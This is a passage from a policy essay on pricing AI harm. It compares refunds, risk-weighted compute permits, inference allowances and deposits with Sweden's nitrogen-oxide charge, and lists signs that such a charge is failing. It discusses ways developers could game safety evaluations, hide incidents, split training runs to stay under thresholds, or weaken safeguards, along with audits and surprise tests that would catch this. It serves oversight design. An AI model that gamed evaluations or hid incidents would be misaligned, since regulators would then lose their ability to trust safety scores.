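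Refunds can also discourage companies from sharing safety methods. Suppose A explains its safeguard to C, and an assessor then finds that C's harm has fallen to $0.40 a unit. The refund falls from $80 to $53.33, so A is $26.67 worse off for having helped. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner identify this problem in theory and suspect that it mattered in Sweden, where the cheap adjustments to combustion were hard to patent, so companies earned nothing by sharing them. The problem would be serious in AI, where developers publish some of their safety research.

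The government could avoid both problems by announcing the refund in advance, at 80 cents a unit. Neither a developer's own improvements nor its rivals' would then change its refund. *Market power and output-based refunding of environmental policy revenues* (Fischer, 2011) finds that when two unequal companies compete, a fixed rebate leads to lower emissions and lower overall costs than a refund that depends on what the companies pay. But the government would have to cover any shortfall. If all three developers reduced their harm to 40 cents a unit, it would collect $120 and pay out $240.

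The unit for the refund matters as much as the unit for the charge. Sweden's refund is based on useful energy, which works well because paper mills and power stations both produce it. A refund per token would pay developers to make their models' answers longer. A refund in proportion to revenue would be safer, because developers would earn it only on what customers pay for.

The law would also need to specify who can join. Sweden keeps nuclear power stations out because they would collect refunds without reducing emissions. If a company selling 100 units of harmless weather forecasts joined the three developers, it would collect $60 and each of the others would get $20 less.

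### Permits weighted by risk

Two proposals from early 2026 would combine measurement with permits instead of refunds. In February, Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposed a cap on the computation used for high-stakes training runs. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier for each developer, so those with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same computation. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules.

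Suppose a permit covers 10^24 FLOP and costs $1 million. At a multiplier of 1, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 100 permits, which cost $100 million. The same run costs $50 million at a multiplier of 0.5 and $200 million at a multiplier of 2. A developer that could cut its multiplier from 2 to 0.5 would save $150 million on that run, so it would have a strong incentive to improve its safeguards or to mislead the evaluators.

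Christoph argues for regulating computation rather than a model's capabilities, because companies already meter computation, while judgements about capabilities are subjective. But the multiplier depends on those judgements. In the example, all three cases use the same amount of computation, and the evaluators decide the remaining factor of four. Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their runs to stay below the threshold, but he doesn't explain how evaluators would arrive at a reliable number.

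Errors in the multiplier also affect the cap. If the government issued 1,000 permits a year, developers could carry out ten such runs at a multiplier of 1, or 20 at 0.5. If the evaluators were right, the 20 runs would add no more risk than the ten. If developers had merely learned to pass the evaluations, the total risk would double while the number of permits stayed the same.

A developer needs its permits before training, when there is no model to test. The regulator could set a provisional multiplier based on the developer's security and its previous model, then require more permits if the finished model did badly in tests. Because training grows more efficient every year, the regulator would also have to keep lowering the cap or raising the multipliers to hold risk steady.

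A cap has an advantage over a charge because the government does not have to guess how developers will respond to a price. Christoph also expects permit trading to direct computation to its most valuable uses. That is less certain with only a few buyers, because the leading developer might buy permits mainly to keep them from its rivals.

### Allowances for running models

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi would leave training alone and give companies free, tradable allowances for the power they use to run models. Their aim is efficiency rather than safety. They want to reduce emissions and help small companies compete. The allocation is:

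*allowances = computation × benchmark × assistance factor*

The benchmark is the power a reasonably efficient company needs per FLOP. The assistance factor lets the government favour some companies, such as those that use clean energy. The two researchers would make the allowances free because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad.

Suppose the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computation, and two companies each perform 100 units of computation, so each receives 100 allowances. One uses 80 units of power and has 20 allowances to sell, while the other uses 120 and has to buy 20.

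Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that companies would use less computation under this system. In their model, a company balances the benefit of more computation against its cost, and chooses:

*computation = (k ÷ (a + b)) ^ (1 ÷ (k + 1))*

Here *a* is the cost of a unit of computation, *b* is the price of the allowance for it, and *k* describes how quickly performance improves with computation. If *k* and *a* are both 1 and *b* is 0.21, computation falls by about 9 percent.

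However, the proof treats each company's allocation as fixed, while under the allocation formula it grows with the company's computation. The efficient company in the example would receive ten more allowances for ten more units of computation but need only eight, so it would profit from doing more. Using an average of the past two years, as the EU does for carbon, would delay this effect but not remove it. The system would therefore reward using less power per FLOP, much as the Swedish charge rewards lower emissions per megawatt-hour, but it might not reduce the number of FLOPs.

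The proposal also assumes that companies report their computation honestly. A company that overstated its FLOPs would receive more allowances without needing any more, because its metered electricity use would stay the same. A regulator would have to check each claim against the number and type of chips. A government that wanted to reward safety could build a safety score into the assistance factor, but this would have the same problem as Christoph's multiplier.

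The same paper mentions a simpler idea, in which a developer pays a deposit and gets it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems for a set period. This would help with developers that might go bankrupt before paying for any damage, because the government would already hold the money. Bornstein and Bedi compare it to bottle deposits, which led people in Michigan to return 95 percent of bottles within a year. But a developer could get its deposit back by hiding an incident, whereas a shop can see whether a bottle has been returned.

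### Signs that the charge is failing

Whichever design it chooses, the government should check it against what happens outside the tests, and should start collecting data before the charge begins. Sweden's agency began its yearly equipment survey only in 1992, when the charge took effect, and Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner say this makes the charge's exact effect on adoption hard to determine.

The most worrying sign would be measured harm per unit of use falling while incidents per unit of use do not. Incident counts should preferably come from victims, insurers and the police, since developers have reason to leave incidents out. The regulator must compare rates rather than totals because use may grow. If measured harm per unit halves while use triples, total incidents should rise by half.

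Any check on whether the charge works must also allow for chance. If a regulator expects incidents to fall from 100 a year to 50 and counts 95, something is wrong with the scores or the counting. But it learns little from counting four when it expected a fall from four to two, because an average of two a year would still produce four or more in about one year in seven. There may be no catastrophes to count, so for those the regulator would have to rely on near misses and surprise tests.

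An AI regulator could correct this by retesting models with questions their developers have never seen and billing the developers for the difference. The Swedish EPA's *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides* describes a useful precedent. At least once a year, an accredited laboratory takes its own measurements beside each plant's meter, and the agency compares the laboratories with one another. If the agency finds an error, it can correct bills up to six years back. The AI regulator could have two assessors test the same model without telling either about the other, and stop using assessors whose scores were regularly too low.

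Scores can mislead in the other direction too. Swedish emissions per megawatt-hour appeared to rise by 7 percent in 2018, but that year's total included large assumed emissions for companies whose measurements had failed inspection. A regulator should publish measured and assumed harm separately.

**Training runs bunched just below a threshold** suggest that developers are avoiding the charge. When Sweden lowered its threshold from 50 to 40 gigawatt-hours in 1996, 15 plants that joined were producing between 50 and 55 gigawatt-hours. Sterner and Höglund suspect that some had held their output just below 50 to avoid the charge. These plants accounted for only 1.7 percent of the energy covered, and Sweden soon lowered the threshold again.

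For AI, the regulator needs a register of training runs that includes those too small to owe anything. If the charge began at 10^26 FLOP, developers might have to report every run above 10^25. With so few large runs each year, a cluster of runs just below the threshold could easily be a coincidence, so the regulator should also check whether a developer divided one project into several runs. If developers are avoiding the charge, the regulator should add related runs together and charge only for computation above the threshold. At $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, a run 1 percent above the threshold would then owe $1 million. If the charge applied to the whole run, the same run would owe $101 million, while a run just below the threshold would owe nothing.

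A fall in charged activity may also mean that **work has moved to providers that don't pay**. To check, the government can compare charged providers' sales, exempt providers' rentals of computing, and customers' total spending on AI. Suppose charged sales fall by 100 trillion tokens while exempt providers' sales rise by 70 trillion more than their earlier growth would suggest. Up to 70 percent of the apparent reduction is then probably work that moved. The government could lower the threshold if the work went to small domestic companies, or charge at the point of sale if it went abroad.

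Another way to check whether a charge works is to compare charged activities with exempt ones. Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides has never covered the boilers in which pulp mills burn their used cooking chemicals. These boilers produced 86 percent of nitrogen oxides from industrial processes in 2023. Process emissions have fallen by only about 18 percent since 1990, while those from industrial combustion have halved. The agency thinks the lack of an incentive can explain the difference, although one kind of emission may also be easier to reduce than the other. The government announced in 2024 that it would bring these boilers into the scheme.

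The fourth sign is **developers cutting safeguards to save computation**, which is most likely if the charge counts the computation used for screening. A fall in the share of computation spent on screening is not enough evidence, since Anthropic's newer classifiers need far less computation than its old ones. The regulator also needs to know what share of traffic the developer screens and how many disguised test attacks get through. If screening falls from 10 to 2 percent of computation and still blocks 95 of 100 test attacks, the developer has become more efficient, but if it now blocks only 70, the developer has cut its protection. The government could discourage such cuts by exempting models that only output a decision to allow or block something, since a developer could hardly sell such a model as a chatbot. It could also require a minimum block rate.

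Developers might also neglect harms that the charge doesn't cover. Swedish operators' efforts to reduce nitrogen oxides increased other pollutants, such as ammonia, and Höglund-Isaksson put the damage at about 23 percent of the total cost of the scheme. An AI developer that paid only for cyber misuse might take staff away from work on biological risks. The regulator should therefore keep testing for these harms and, if they get worse, add them to the charge or set a minimum standard.

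### When another policy should take over

Some failures cannot be fixed well by adjusting the charge. If developers can keep improving their safety scores without becoming safer, the discount for measured safety should end, leaving a plain charge on volume, or another policy should replace the charge.

Liability suits harms with an identifiable victim and cause, provided that the developer can afford the damages. If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, a court can assess the damage afterwards and order the developer to pay, so no one has to estimate the harm per token. Liability works poorly for carbon emissions or for small losses spread over millions of people, who have no reason to sue individually. Where liability and the charge overlap, the charge should cover only the harm that courts don't already make developers pay for.

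Licensing suits precautions, such as encrypting a model's weights, that regulators can check more easily than they can measure the remaining risk. A licence also prevents a careless developer from paying the assumed rate every year to avoid inspection.

A limit, with a restricted trial before release where possible, is still better than a charge when one mistake could be catastrophic or irreversible. Refunds are especially unsuitable in such cases. If all three developers did $1.20 of harm a unit, each would pay $120 and get $120 back, so an industry of equally dangerous companies would pay nothing overall.

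Sweden uses a limit and a charge together. Each plant's permit sets the most it may emit, and the charge gives its operator a reason to emit less than that. A government could do the same with AI by requiring every powerful model to meet a minimum safety standard and charging for the harm that remained. If the measurements behind the charge proved unreliable, the minimum standard would still apply.
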